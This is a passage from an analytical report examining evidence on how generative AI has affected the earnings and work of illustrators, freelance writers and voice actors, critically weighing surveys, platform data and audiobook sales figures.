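| Commission revenue (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.567 | up 56 | up 76 |

The corrected figures are consistent, since 0.53 × 3.35 ≈ 1.76. On average, an artist who drew tachie had more than three times as many orders as before, but they were worth about half as much each.

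The average price can fall 47 percent without artists halving their rates. Suppose 100 clients a week offered 800 yuan each before the leak and still do, but they are joined by 235 people who could never afford a drawing before and offer about 264 yuan each. The average offer drops 47 percent, to about 424 yuan, although no existing client offers less. Something like this seems to have happened, because prices for commercial orders, which let the client use the picture for business, fell only about 9 percent, while prices for personal orders fell by more than 60 percent and their number multiplied. These changes are measured from the lowest amount in each client's stated budget, not from what the artist finally received.

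The study's design is too weak to support its conclusion that every party gained. It has only one affected category and one comparison category, so any other change in either after October 2022, such as a slump in wallpapers or a promotion for character art, would look like an effect of the leak. The paper's standard errors are almost zero, but with only two categories they can't capture the uncertainty from such changes. The rise in commercial orders is also hard to reconcile with the 17 percent fall in image-related posts that Demirci and colleagues found on a larger, more general platform.

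Zhang and colleagues also report that artists who had registered before the leak won 97 percent of the orders after it, and infer that newcomers with AI did not take over the market. This is true of new accounts up to February 2023, when the data end. But artists with older accounts could use the leaked model too, so the figure can't show how many of those drawings a person drew.

### What illustrators report

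Surveys can cover the commissions that these websites miss, including the losses that illustrators reported to the Society of Authors. The most detailed recent survey is American. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists, including illustrators, graphic designers and tattoo artists, between October 2025 and January 2026. Of those who answered each question, 54 percent said AI had reduced their income and 43 percent were neutral, while 90 percent said it had reduced their opportunities to earn.

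The Carnegie Mellon University researchers checked that respondents were artists by asking for a portfolio or other evidence. This guards against fraud but not selection bias. They recruited 35 people through a convention and trusted artists, and the other 343 through social media, where artists in the first author's network shared the invitation. Jiang and colleagues warn that presenting the survey as a study of workplace effects may have attracted people with stronger and more negative views.

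Of the 378 respondents in the American sample, 99 percent disliked generative AI and 85 percent never used it in their work. In a December 2025 survey by the Japan Illustration Association, reported by Unseen Japan, 59 percent of illustrators and 76 percent of manga artists disliked AI. Attitudes may differ between the countries, but the American sample looks unusually hostile. Pollsters often correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but that can't work here because only about four respondents did not dislike AI, too few to represent everyone else who doesn't.

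Still, the answers on income are more reliable than those on opportunities, because artists can only guess at the jobs they were never offered. Almost all the respondents dislike AI, yet 43 percent did not blame it for any loss of income, so they were not simply protesting against it.

Their comments also describe how the work is changing. One 3D artist avoids image generators but has had to work from AI pictures supplied by clients, much as translators correct machine drafts. Most respondents whose clients or bosses discouraged AI were freelancers, while those under pressure to use it tended to be employees. One illustrator said publishers enforce a ban on AI while advertisers are less strict. If so, people who draw for advertising would lose work first, and a survey of book illustrators would miss those losses.

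### Two Japanese surveys, 12 percent and 22 percent

In October 2025, the Freelance League of Japan collected 24,991 responses to an online survey. About 12 percent of respondents said generative AI had reduced their earnings, according to Amber V's *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI “a serious threat”*. Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports that 22 percent of about 300 visual creators said AI had reduced their income in the past year, in a survey run in March and April 2026 by the Nikkei newspaper and a separate group, the Freelance Association. Because the surveys were run by different organizations and had very different sample sizes, they don't show that losses almost doubled in five months.

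The difference is too large to be due to chance. The margin of error is about 0.4 points either way with 24,991 answers and about 5 points with 300.

Some of the difference comes from who answered. The League's respondents included writers and others who don't draw, and only 71 percent were illustrators, manga artists or animators. If all the losses had fallen on those who draw, their rate would be

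12 ÷ 0.713 ≈ 17 percent.

That is the most this explanation can account for, and it requires that not one writer or designer lost income.

The definition of a loss probably matters more. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* splits the League's figure into 9.3 percent who lost between 10 and 50 percent of their income and 2.7 percent who lost more than half. These add up to the headline 12 percent, so that figure seems to leave out anyone who lost less than a tenth. The 22 percent apparently includes losses of any size.

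The surveys can be compared more fairly on large losses. In the Nikkei survey, a fifth of the 22 percent said their sales had fallen by half or more. That is 4.4 percent of all respondents, or about 13 people. The margin of error is about 2 points, so this figure is compatible with the League's 2.7 percent. The two surveys are not good evidence that serious losses became more common between October and April.

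The Nikkei and League figures may both be unrepresentative, even though they agree. The Freelance Association recruited respondents for an earlier survey through its email newsletter and social media accounts, and received 472 answers (Freelance Association Japan, 2024). If it recruited the same way in 2026, the Nikkei figure comes from an opt-in survey. The League's figure probably does too.

Both surveys also show the gap between fear and loss found in British surveys. In the League's survey, 88.6 percent saw generative AI as a serious threat to their livelihood, about seven times the share who had lost earnings. Creators were already worried in May 2023, when 58.5 percent of nearly 27,000 surveyed in Japan feared losing their jobs, according to The Japan Times (2023). The early labor signal in that survey was not this widespread worry but the few reports that a client had already ended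 a contract, and one creator had been told that AI could generate pictures instantly.

In the Nikkei survey, the most common reason given for falling income was that clients had replaced the work with AI, cited by 40 percent, while 24 percent named competitors who use AI. Work lost to competitors would not appear in a count of commissions, because the client still pays a different illustrator. However, 24 percent reported that clients had asked them to prove they had *not* used AI.

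### Evidence that illustrators are not losing

The economist Christos Makridis looked for losses in broader data, using Gallup's panel of American workers and federal labor statistics for a study in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, he concludes that there is little evidence so far that generative AI has broadly reduced artists' earnings. This weighs against any claim that AI has devastated the arts as a whole. It is weaker evidence about illustrators, because they are a small part of the arts and federal occupation codes group them with painters.

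Surveys of illustrators' earnings have a different problem, because the trade may be shrinking. Hireillo, a service for professional illustrators, based its *State of Illustration 2025* on about 1,500 artists and other creative professionals surveyed over several years. The report points to a decline in the number of illustrators, according to downthetubes' *Hireillo's new State of Illustration 2025 report points to decline*. In a shrinking trade, median earnings among full-time illustrators could rise even if AI had done harm. Suppose five illustrators earn $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000. The median is the middle figure, $30,000. If the two lowest earners quit and the others each lose a tenth of their income, the remaining three earn $27,000, $36,000 and $45,000. The median has risen by a fifth, though all five earn less from illustration. To avoid this, a survey has to follow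 the same people from year to year, including those who leave.

The most optimistic figures come from Adobe, which makes Photoshop, sells the image generator Firefly, and gains if artists believe AI helps them. *Creatives say AI is helping them meet growing demand for content* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten creative professionals said generative AI had improved their work, and that on average they used it on more than 40 percent of their projects. Adobe's "creatives" are a wider group than illustrators. The Japan Illustration Association found that web and graphic designers tended to see AI as useful, so a sample with many designers will give more positive answers.

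Even if Adobe's figures are accurate, they describe augmentation and don't show whether clients are buying more or less of illustrators' work. The Nikkei survey is more useful because it covers gains as well as losses. Nine percent of respondents said their income had increased, 22 percent said AI had reduced it, and 49 percent reported no change.

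## What has happened to freelance writers?

A shop owner who commissions a product description usually sends the writer a short brief, such as 100 friendly words about a ceramic teapot, mentioning that it is dishwasher-safe. The same brief works almost unchanged as a chatbot prompt. The owner can also judge the result, because it is in her own language and she knows the teapot, whereas a company that buys a translation into Japanese often has no one on staff who can read it.

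Web copy, product descriptions and blog posts were exposed to AI first. *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* (Stephany, 2026) calls such work commodified, meaning that clients can describe the task clearly and compare the results easily. Most of these jobs are also small. Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was cutting into contracts of $500 or less, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

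The owner's judgment has limits. She can see that the description reads well, but not whether it will sell teapots.

### Copywriters' accounts, 2023 to 2026

The best-documented early case is that of a staff writer, Olivia Lipkin, a 25-year-old copywriter at a San Francisco technology startup and the main subject of *ChatGPT took their jobs. Now they walk dogs and fix air conditioners* (Verma and De Vynck, 2023). Her assignments dwindled after ChatGPT came out, and her managers began calling her "Olivia/ChatGPT" on the company's messaging system, according to Business Insider. The company laid her off in April 2023 without giving a reason. She later saw messages in which managers wrote that ChatGPT was cheaper than paying a writer. Few workers see their employer's reasoning, so her account is much better evidence of cause than most.

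Freelancers reported similar losses. Eric Fein, a writer in Illinois, had lost many of his jobs to ChatGPT by June 2023 and planned to train in heating and air conditioning. In *I Lost My Job to ChatGPT and Was Made Obsolete*, Hanley describes losing clients to the chatbot, going three months without work, and then taking a job handing out samples in grocery stores.

Accounts collected later are harder to interpret. Merchant's series "AI Killed My Job" covered copywriters in December 2025. disassociated's *Copywriters who lost work to AI tell their stories* (2025), a blog post, quotes one who was laid off by a small marketing startup in spring 2023, after about six months there, along with most of the staff. The startup may simply have been running out of money. The blogger, a part-time copywriter, had not lost work, because their firm had so far persuaded its clients to keep using people.

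A British magazine provides the clearest example of how the stated cause of lost work can change. *Take a Break fiction magazine pauses commissions and starts using AI* (Brooker, 2026) reports that Take a Break Fiction Feast, a monthly that buys short stories, emailed its regular writers on 12 June 2026 to say it was pausing commissions because it had too many stories. The email did not mention AI, but a second one, on 1 July, said the magazine had introduced AI tools for the stories its own staff produce. Pangram, which makes AI-text detection software, rated those stories as entirely AI-generated. Writers surveyed in late June would have attributed their lost work to oversupply, but by July they would have attributed it to AI. Both reasons could be true, since a magazine with a stockpile of stories has less to lose by trying AI.

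*AI has taken my job* (Bagwell, 2026) is by one of the magazine's contributors, who had published more than 300 stories in 15 years. Some months before he lost the work, he asked ChatGPT for a 700-word love story with a satisfying ending, and he thought the result was as good as anything he had written. By 2026 clients could replace some commissioned fiction with AI as easily as they had replaced product descriptions in 2023.

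Not every writer who leaves blames AI. In *AI Didn't Kill My Writing Jobs. People Did*, Tepfenhart (November 2026) announced that she was giving up freelance writing after 20 years because of how people had treated her. A count of writers leaving the trade would include both her and Fein.

### Paid work repairing AI drafts

Some writers kept working by editing AI drafts. In early 2023, a man the BBC calls Benjamin Miller led more than 60 writers and editors who produced articles promoting a technology company (Germain, *AI took their jobs*). Management first used AI for part of the process and later for whole articles. Miller ended up as the only person left on the team, editing the AI's prose to sound human (Futurism, *Writing Wrongs*). One copywriter in Merchant's collection now edits AI drafts at a steep discount (Willison, 2025, *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry*).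 In Gujarat, Kashish Barot removes telltale sentence patterns from AI copy for American clients (Bearne, *I'm being paid to fix issues caused by AI*).

Correcting AI output is the copywriter's version of post-editing, and platforms report that this work is growing. Listings for it on Freelancer.com rose 87 percent between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760, and such jobs on Upwork rose 70 percent in a year. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, the two figures measure different things. Freelancer.com found its listings by searching for phrases such as "AI hallucination", which clients had little reason to type a few years ago. Part of the rise may therefore reflect a change in how clients describe the work.

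The numbers are also small. An 87 percent rise to 10,760 means about 5,000 more listings worldwide, and graphic design accounted for more of them than any other category. By comparison, clients posted more than 2.2 million jobs on Upwork alone in 2025. Freelancers told the Guardian that a repair can take as long as starting again and that clients budget for a quick fix. Kym Dunbar, an Australian writer and editor, expects most of this work to disappear within five to ten years as the models improve.

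### The OpenAI and Upwork study

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, November 2026) compares what people do in ChatGPT with what clients ask for on Upwork. Three of the six researchers work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the other three work at Upwork.

The researchers aimed to sample 5,556 conversations a month from consumer ChatGPT accounts between January 2025 and June 2026, or about 100,000 in all. A language model assigned each conversation to one of Upwork's 64 kinds of work. The researchers discarded schoolwork, conversations of unclear purpose, and those that matched no category, which left 36,896. The table gives some of the results. Its 2025 shares are the 2026 shares minus the reported changes.

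| Kind of work | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2025 | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 14.5 percent | 1.84 percent | 1.27 percent |
| Professional and business writing | 10.2 percent | 0.51 percent | 0.41 percent |
| Customer service and tech support | 6.5 percent | 1.12 percent | 1.23 percent |
| Digital marketing | 0.9 percent | 8.32 percent | 8.51 percent |
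| Video and animation | 1.0 percent | 8.60 percent | 9.98 percent |

Content writing, which covers blogs, articles, scripts and creative pieces, lost almost a third of its share of Upwork posts in a single year.

Over the two years from early 2023 to early 2025, content-writing posts fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork posts overall. Chin and colleagues give neither rate, but their shares allow a rough estimate. They say content writing's share of ChatGPT use in early 2025 was about three times its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. If the ChatGPT share was then close to its average of 14.5 percent, content writing made up about 4.8 percent of Upwork posts in early 2023, against 1.84 percent two years later. Let x be the fall in all posts and 2x the fall in content writing. Then

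(1 − 2x) ÷ (1 − x) = 1.84 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 0.38,

which makes x about 0.38. On that estimate Upwork lost nearly two fifths of its posts, and content writing lost about three quarters. If writing fell two and a half times as fast as the rest, the figures would be 29 and 73 percent. Even these understate the full fall, because ChatGPT was already available in early 2023 and Demirci and colleagues found that writing posts had dropped 30 percent relative to manual work by that July.

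The researchers then compared 63 kinds of work. For each, they divided its share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023, and called the result its AI intensity. If people use ChatGPT instead of hiring freelancers, work with high intensity should lose share on Upwork and work with low intensity should gain it. That held for 43 of the 63. Of the other 20, six had high intensity but gained share, and 14 had low intensity but lost it.

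About half of the categories would fit the pattern by luck alone, so 43 is more than chance would normally produce. The calculation is also slightly biased against the pattern, because both the intensity of ChatGPT use and the change in share are divided by the early-2023 share. If clients happened to post unusually many jobs of some kind in early 2023, ChatGPT use for that work will look low and its share of Upwork jobs will appear to shrink, which counts as an exception.

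Even so, shares of posts cannot prove substitution. Shares add up to 100 percent, so when writing collapses, other categories gain share even if they have no more jobs than before. Chin and colleagues say video and animation posts grew by about a third relative to the marketplace. If the marketplace shrank by 30 percent, clients would have posted about 7 percent fewer video and animation jobs (1.33 × 0.7 ≈ 0.93).

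The ChatGPT figures are also hard to interpret. People use consumer accounts for work, but also for personal writing, such as bedtime stories, that they would never have hired a copywriter to do. The customer service category includes people asking for help with their own problems, which may explain why it is common in ChatGPT yet gained share on Upwork. The sample also excludes business accounts, which a marketing department that has replaced its freelancers would most likely use. The data do not link people who draft blog posts in ChatGPT to clients who stopped posting jobs. According to its appendix, the study does not identify a causal effect or measure the growth of the marketplace as a whole.

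Both employers, OpenAI and Upwork, gain from a reassuring answer, because OpenAI's product would seem to take less work from people and Upwork's clients would still seem to need freelancers. The summary emphasizes that there is no "simple substitution pattern". The finding on content writing is more credible because it runs against both companies' interests, while the encouraging findings deserve more caution. Fixed-price jobs involving AI had budgets 52 percent higher than other jobs of the same kind, but posted hourly rates were only about 1.5 percent higher, so the projects are mostly larger rather than better paid by the hour. Few writers will benefit, because AI-generated written content fell as a share of these AI-related jobs between 2023 and 2025.

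The study gives only shares, so outsiders who want numbers of posts rely on counts such as one by the data firm Vollna, reported by 虎嗅网. Vollna found that posts fell in 11 of 12 categories in 2025, including by 32 percent in writing, 27 percent in IT and networking, and 20 percent in translation. IT work is also exposed to AI, so the small gap between writing and IT does not mean that AI explains only a small part of writing's fall.

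### Self-published fiction on Amazon

Authors who sell directly to readers have no client who could replace them with AI, but they can still lose income if AI-generated books crowd the market, much as AI images crowded the stock-image site that Goldberg and Lam studied. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 14,419 self-published e-books in genres such as romance, fantasy and crime, released between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of each book through Pangram's AI detector and matched each book to its daily Amazon sales.

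In a fifth of the books, the detector flagged more than 25 percent of the passages as AI text. These books earned 11 percent of the revenue in the period around their release. But their share of all sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by the second quarter of 2026.

The paper's most striking comparison is that the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold, so the average selling title earned about 54 percent less. Much of that comes from the design of the sample, which contains no books released before January 2023. Suppose authors released 100 books every quarter, and each earned $1,000 in its first quarter and $300 in every later one. In the first quarter 100 titles earn $100,000. In the thirteenth, 1,300 titles earn

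100 × $1,000 + 1,200 × $300 = $460,000.

Titles have grown 13-fold and revenue 4.6-fold, and the average title earns 65 percent less, with no AI involved.

A second comparison avoids this problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared books released in 2023 and 2025 by their revenue from advance orders and the first 90 days on sale. Among books with no detected AI text, revenue per selling title fell in seven of eight genres. Poorly selling AI books can't explain this drop because the calculation excludes them. In the eighth genre, which covers fantasy, the supernatural and horror, revenue rose 35 percent. This was also the genre where AI text appeared last and was least common.

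This supports dilution, in which the same readers' money spreads over more titles, but doesn't prove it. Revenue per title rose in 2024, when AI books were already multiplying, before it fell in 2025. Fantasy, the one exceptional genre, is also weak evidence, because it could have been popular for reasons unrelated to AI. AI books that escaped detection would count as human and might lower the average for human books. Chakrabarty and colleagues call their comparisons associational. One of the five largest publishers supplied the sales data, and publishers have an interest in the copyright cases that the paper addresses.

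### What the Cambridge novelists lost

In a University of Cambridge survey of 258 British novelists, about 39 percent said generative AI had already reduced their income. This does not confirm that AI books are taking readers. The researchers surveyed the novelists between February and May 2025, and 90 percent had traditional publishers, so they overlap little with the self-published authors on Amazon.

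Many of their losses came from work other than novels. Clementine Collett, who ran the survey, said most authors depend on income such as freelance copywriting or translation, and that this was drying up. The median British author earned £7,000 from writing in 2022. A novelist earning that much who loses a £3,000 contract for company brochures loses a large part of her writing income, even if her novels sell as well as before. The 39 percent partly reflects the same losses that copywriters and translators describe, so adding it to theirs would count some work twice.

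Some novelists reported competition from AI books, including books on Amazon under their names that they had not written. The survey's published results don't separate these losses from lost side work. The share who expected AI to reduce their future income, 85 percent, was about twice the share who reported a loss.

### Boom, budgets, offshoring and search

Some of the fall in writing work may have had nothing to do with chatbots. One possible cause is the pandemic boom in online business, which raised demand for freelance work in 2021 and was bound to fade. The firms in Stevens's payment data were already spending less on freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT came out. But most of the decline from a fading boom should come early, and content writing was still losing share of a shrinking marketplace in 2026, five years after the supposed peak. The end of a site-wide boom would also affect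 the whole site, so it could explain the general decline better than writing's additional losses.

Weak advertising budgets are a more specific alternative explanation, because marketing departments buy most commissioned copy. If companies had cut marketing as a whole, freelance marketing work should have fallen along with writing. Instead, digital marketing gained a little share on Upwork between early 2025 and early 2026. Total posts appear to have fallen 19 percent in the first half of 2026, by Vollna's count. If that was the fall over the year, digital marketing posts dropped about 17 percent and content-writing posts about 44 percent. Companies seem to have bought less marketing help, but that accounts for well under half of the fall in writing posts.

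In Russia, freelancers' activity also fell in work with text, with no comparable fall in marketing or programming, according to a Higher School of Economics study reported in the Izvestia article *Злоба пера* (Ионина, 2026). The study measured what freelancers did rather than what clients ordered, and other shocks to Russia's economy may have affected the results. Still, it is useful evidence that the gap between writing and marketing appears in a separate market.

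Offshoring can explain some individual losses. Brian Groh, an American copywriter, saw marketing departments hire cheaper contractors overseas before they turned to AI, according to The Decoder. But offshoring poorly explains the fall in job posts on worldwide platforms, because a client looking abroad for a cheaper writer is likely to post the job there.

A fall in search traffic is the hardest alternative explanation to dismiss. Companies commission many blog posts mainly to attract visitors from Google. If Google uses AI to answer a question on its own page, fewer people click through and the post is worth less, so a company could stop buying posts without using AI to write any. AI would then have caused the loss by changing readers' habits rather than by replacing the writer, who would see only that the orders had stopped.

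Google's AI-written answers did not cause the first fall in posts, because Google began showing them to all its American users in May 2024, ten months after the last posts that Demirci and colleagues counted. The steep fall in posts for "About Us" pages that Teutloff and colleagues found also came before that date, and few companies write those pages to attract searchers. The AI answers could explain part of the decline in blog posts since 2024. Google's August 2026 update to its spam filters may have penalized mass-produced AI copy, according to Search Engine Journal, although Google had not said so. If it did, companies would have a reason to pay writers again, and orders for blog posts should recover while orders for "About Us" pages stay low.

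## What has happened to voice actors?

Voice actors read scripts for advertisements, training videos, audiobooks, video games and dubbed films. Of the four trades, voice acting has the least evidence. No published study appears to have isolated voice work in platform or payroll records, and official statistics presumably count most voice actors simply as actors. Forecasters have to rely on a few surveys by trade bodies and agencies, some news reports, and audiobook publishers' sales figures.

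### Which kinds of voice work are at risk

A safety-training video needs a clear reading of a script that may change every year. With a synthetic voice, a company can change one sentence without booking another recording session. Podcastle's *Will AI Kill the Voiceover Artist?* (2025) lists corporate training videos, product explainers and social media ads as the work where AI voices appeal most to businesses. Podcastle sells such voices, so the list describes its target market and doesn't show how many narrators have lost work. It does fit the experience of copywriters, who lost their simplest and most repetitive jobs first.

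Advertising agencies often need a temporary reading to time a commercial before recording the final version. The public never hears this draft, so a synthetic voice will usually do. The voice marketplace Voices surveyed agencies in 2025 and reported in *Interest in Voice AI Continues to Grow* (2025) that they agreed the human voice still prevails. That could be true of finished commercials even if actors had lost all their paid work on drafts, and nobody seems to have counted the drafts. Voices also sells both AI clones and actors' services, so it has a commercial reason to please buyers of each.

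Reported losses in games are at the entry level. Two voice actors told Aftermath that beginners can no longer depend on voice matching (imitating a character's established voice) to enter the industry. Epic Games used AI to recreate James Earl Jones's voice as Darth Vader, and Jones had signed away the rights before he died. Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, collected 1,067 reports of harm from voice AI, and only voice actors and celebrities described losing work. One case involved AI-made "pick-ups", the short lines that actors normally re-record late in production, in a game already on sale. The study was designed to classify harms such as fraud and impersonation, so it can't show how common lost work is.

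Dubbing has the least evidence. Mollman (2023) reported in *A.I. firms are trying to replace voice actors* that AI companies were hiring voice actors to help build their replacements. This shows what the companies intended, but not whether dubbing work has disappeared.

Prices may also have fallen for older reasons unrelated to AI. Fox (2026), in *NAVA President Tim Friedlander on the Future of Voice Acting*, notes that online casting changed how actors find work and that home studios made location matter far less. A narrator in New York therefore competes with many more people than she did 15 years ago. One actor who had left Voices.com, as the marketplace was then known, told NYCity Lens that its suggested prices were pulling rates down.

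### The American surveys

The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), a US non-profit, surveys the trade every year. Its June press release, *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs* (2026), reports that 21 percent of respondents knew they had lost work to synthetic voices, up six points from a year earlier. The "nearly 15 percent" in the title seems to be left over from the previous survey. Enterprise DNA's *Voice Actors Head to DC as AI Job Losses Hit 21 Percent* (2026), which repeats an earlier NAVA release, puts the 2025 figure at 14 percent, which would make the rise seven points.

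NAVA received 1,379 responses in 2026 and 1,305 in 2025. If both groups had been random samples of voice actors, the standard error of the difference between them would be

√(0.21 × 0.79 ÷ 1,379 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 1,305) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

A rise of six points is four times that, so chance would almost never produce it. But neither sample was random, and the formula accounts for no source of error other than chance. NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2025) and *The State of Voiceover* (2026) both report finding respondents through social media posts, voice-over groups on Facebook, and a contact list, which had about 3,000 people for the 2025 survey and about 4,000 for the 2026 survey. The 2026 survey also stayed open for 32 days instead of 17.

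A changed mix of respondents could therefore produce some or all of the rise. In 2025, 15 respondents had lost work for every 85 who had not, a ratio of 0.18. In 2026 it was 21 to 79, a ratio of 0.27. If the true share among all voice actors had stayed the same, then people who had lost work would have to be

0.27 ÷ 0.18 = 1.5

times as likely to reply as before, relative to everyone else. That could happen if the thousand new names on the list were mostly people who had joined because AI was costing them work. It would be a large shift for one year, though, so part of the rise is probably real.

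The wording of the question matters as much as the mix. NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2024) asked, "Have you ever knowingly lost a job to a synthetic voice?" If the association kept that wording, the 21 percent is cumulative, since a person who has lost a job once will answer yes in every later survey. BriefGlance's *Voices of Concern* instead describes the 21 percent as having lost work in the past year. If the figure is cumulative and the two samples are comparable, 6 of every 85 previously unaffected actors, or about 7 percent, lost a job to AI for the first time during the year. If it covers a single year, 21 percent lost work in that year, three times as many.

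The next survey will help show whether the rise was real. If 7 percent of the remaining 79 percent lose a first job to AI each year, the cumulative figure should reach about 27 percent in early 2027. If it stays near 21 percent, the 2026 jump probably came mostly from differences in who answered. NAVA could also ask people when they first lost a job to a synthetic voice. If 15 percent of the 2026 respondents had done so before February 2025, the two samples would look alike. If 20 percent had, most of the apparent rise would come from a different mix of people. To protect respondents' privacy, NAVA collects no names, email addresses or IP addresses, so it can't match individuals across surveys or rule out that some people answered the same survey twice.

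"Knowingly" also covers evidence of very different quality. In the AI section of its 2026 survey, NAVA asked people how they found out about the loss. Some were told by the client, some had work stop with little or no notice, and some heard a synthetic version of their own voice in use. The client's statement is good evidence of the cause, but work can also stop because the client went bankrupt or hired someone cheaper. As in other trades, actors can't report losses they never learned about.

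As with other trade bodies, the association campaigns on the issue it measures, and it presented the 2026 results at events in Washington.

### A British agency's survey

A British voice-over agency asks its subscribing voice actors how their revenue changed, for any reason, over the previous 12 months. The table compares its *State of the Industry Report 2024* (2025), based on a survey in December 2024, with its *State of the Industry Report 2025*.

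| Change in revenue over 12 months | 2024 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Fell significantly | 39.4 percent | 36 percent |
| Fell slightly | 36.4 percent | 29 percent |
| Stayed about the same | 11.1 percent | 10 percent |
| Rose slightly | 12.1 percent | about 17 percent |
| Rose significantly | 1.0 percent | over 7 percent |

Most respondents were still losing income in the second survey, but the share whose income rose had grown from 13 percent to nearly 25 percent. Losses to AI increased in the American surveys, which can happen even as fewer people lose income each year, because cumulative surveys like NAVA's count everyone who has ever lost work. Suppose an actor's earnings fell from £40,000 to £20,000 in 2024 because clients switched to AI, then rose to £24,000 in 2025. Her income would count as rising in a survey like the agency's, but she would still count as having lost work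 in one like NAVA's.

The British improvement may also be partly due to chance. The agency doesn't give the number of respondents, but the 2024 percentages match 39, 36, 11, 12 and 1 people out of 99. If the second survey was about the same size, the standard error of the 12-point rise is about 5.5 points, even for a random sample. The rise is a little more than twice that, so it is probably not all chance, but the true rise could be much smaller or larger than 12 points. The second survey would also have missed subscribers who had given up voice work.

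The agency sells human voices, so it has a reason to sound hopeful. It stresses that 36 percent of respondents who spent over eight hours a month on marketing kept or increased their income, compared with 30 percent of those who spent less than an hour. With around 100 respondents, a six-point gap between subgroups means very little. The subgroup figures also average about 32 percent, while the overall results imply 35 percent, so there is a small error somewhere.

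Some respondents wrote that the industry's problems were "not solely AI related" and wondered whether too many people were now offering their voices. In the 2025 report, 55 percent named the contraction of the creative industries as their main concern about AI, up from 44 percent a year earlier. The share who earned over 95 percent of their income from voice work fell from around 40 percent to 30 percent in two years, which is consistent with work becoming scarcer, whatever the cause.

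### Counting AI audiobooks

Audiobooks are the only part of the trade with market data. Sales revenue grew 9 percent in 2025, while the number of active titles grew 43 percent, to more than 750,000, according to the American publishers' annual release, reproduced in Price's *Audio Publishers Association Reports Audiobook Sales Jump 9% to $2.43 Billion* (2026). AI narration probably accounts for a good part of the new titles. Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, had between 50,000 and 60,000 titles read by its synthetic "Virtual Voice" by mid-2025, according to VoxBooster's *Audiobook Statistics 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post that credits TechCrunch and Bloomberg.

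Yet AI-narrated books brought in only 0.03 percent of audiobook revenue in 2025, according to the association's figures as reported by PPC Land (2026). That is

$2.43 billion × 0.0003 ≈ $730,000.

Spread over 50,000 titles, it would come to about $15 each.

AI has made audiobooks very cheap to produce, so the number of titles is a poor measure of lost work. A narrator loses a job only when a publisher would have hired her for that book, and many AI-narrated books are ones that nobody would have paid a person to read. Audible (2025) describes AI as a way to release titles that might otherwise never be produced in audio, and points to the millions of books that have no audio edition.

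Sales are a better measure of what listeners want, but they don't show how much work narrators have lost either. Many narrators earn a fee for each finished hour, however well the book sells. Suppose a publisher has 100 slow-selling novels and would have paid narrators $3,000 per book to record the best five. It uses AI to record all 100 instead, and each recording earns $15. The catalog grows by 100 titles and AI sales come to $1,500, but neither figure shows that narrators lost five jobs worth $15,000. To estimate the loss, a forecaster needs to know how many hours publishers pay people to record each year, and at what rate. Audible says it hired more narrators in 2023 and 2024 than ever before. That is evidence against an early collapse, but it comes from a company that also sells AI narration, stops before 2025, and doesn't show how much work each narrator got.

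### Is the 0.03 percent believable?

The novelist Dan Holloway, who reports on self-publishing, doubts that AI-narrated books make up 0.03 percent of audiobook sales. In *Audiobook Growth Returns to Double Digits*, he multiplies that share by 750,000 titles to get roughly 250 AI-narrated books, which he finds implausibly few. It would be, but the figure is a share of sales, not of titles, so it is consistent with thousands of AI-narrated books that barely sell.

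Listening time provides a better test. *US Audiobook Sales Increased 9 Percent Last Year* (Friedman, 2026) sets the sales figure beside Audible's announcement of more than 50 million minutes, or about 833,000 hours, of listening to AI audio. If all of that listening took place in 2025 and produced all of the $730,000, revenue was about 88 cents an hour, or nearly $9 per listener for a ten-hour book. The two figures are compatible, although Audible may have counted a longer period and other companies also sell AI-narrated books.

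The more serious doubt is about coverage, because the association's total includes only members who supply data (Publishers Weekly, *Audiobook Sales Rose 13% in 2024 to $2.2 Billion*, 2025). For an earlier edition, 28 publishers did so (Audio Publishers Association, *APA Sales & Consumer Data*). Audible is among them, but it isn't clear whether its reported sales include self-published books with synthetic narration. Self-published authors, who have the most to gain from free narration, mostly sell outside the member companies. The total also excludes listening that earns publishers nothing, such as pirated recordings on YouTube. But even if AI narration's true share were 30 times larger, it would still be less than 1 percent of sales.

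Listeners seem to be getting warier of AI narration. The share willing to try an AI-narrated book fell from 77 percent to 70 percent over two years, according to *The State of AI Audiobooks in 2025* (2025), and then to 61 percent in 2026. The share who had ever tried one was 19 percent in the earlier survey and 16 percent in 2026. A listener who has tried one can't later become someone who never has, so this fall must come from sampling error or a different mix of listeners, such as more newcomers to audiobooks. Answers to NAVA's "ever" question could shift for the same reasons, in either direction.

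### Actors who license their voices

Some actors now sell the right to use a replica, a synthetic copy of their voice. Audible lets narrators use replicas on its marketplace for independent authors, and 404 Media's *Voiceover Artists Weigh the 'Faustian Bargain' of Lending Their Talents to AI* describes online job boards filling with well-paid work recording voices for AI companies. These recording jobs add to the number of voice jobs on offer while helping to reduce later demand for actors, so job posts could increase even as ordinary narration work declines.

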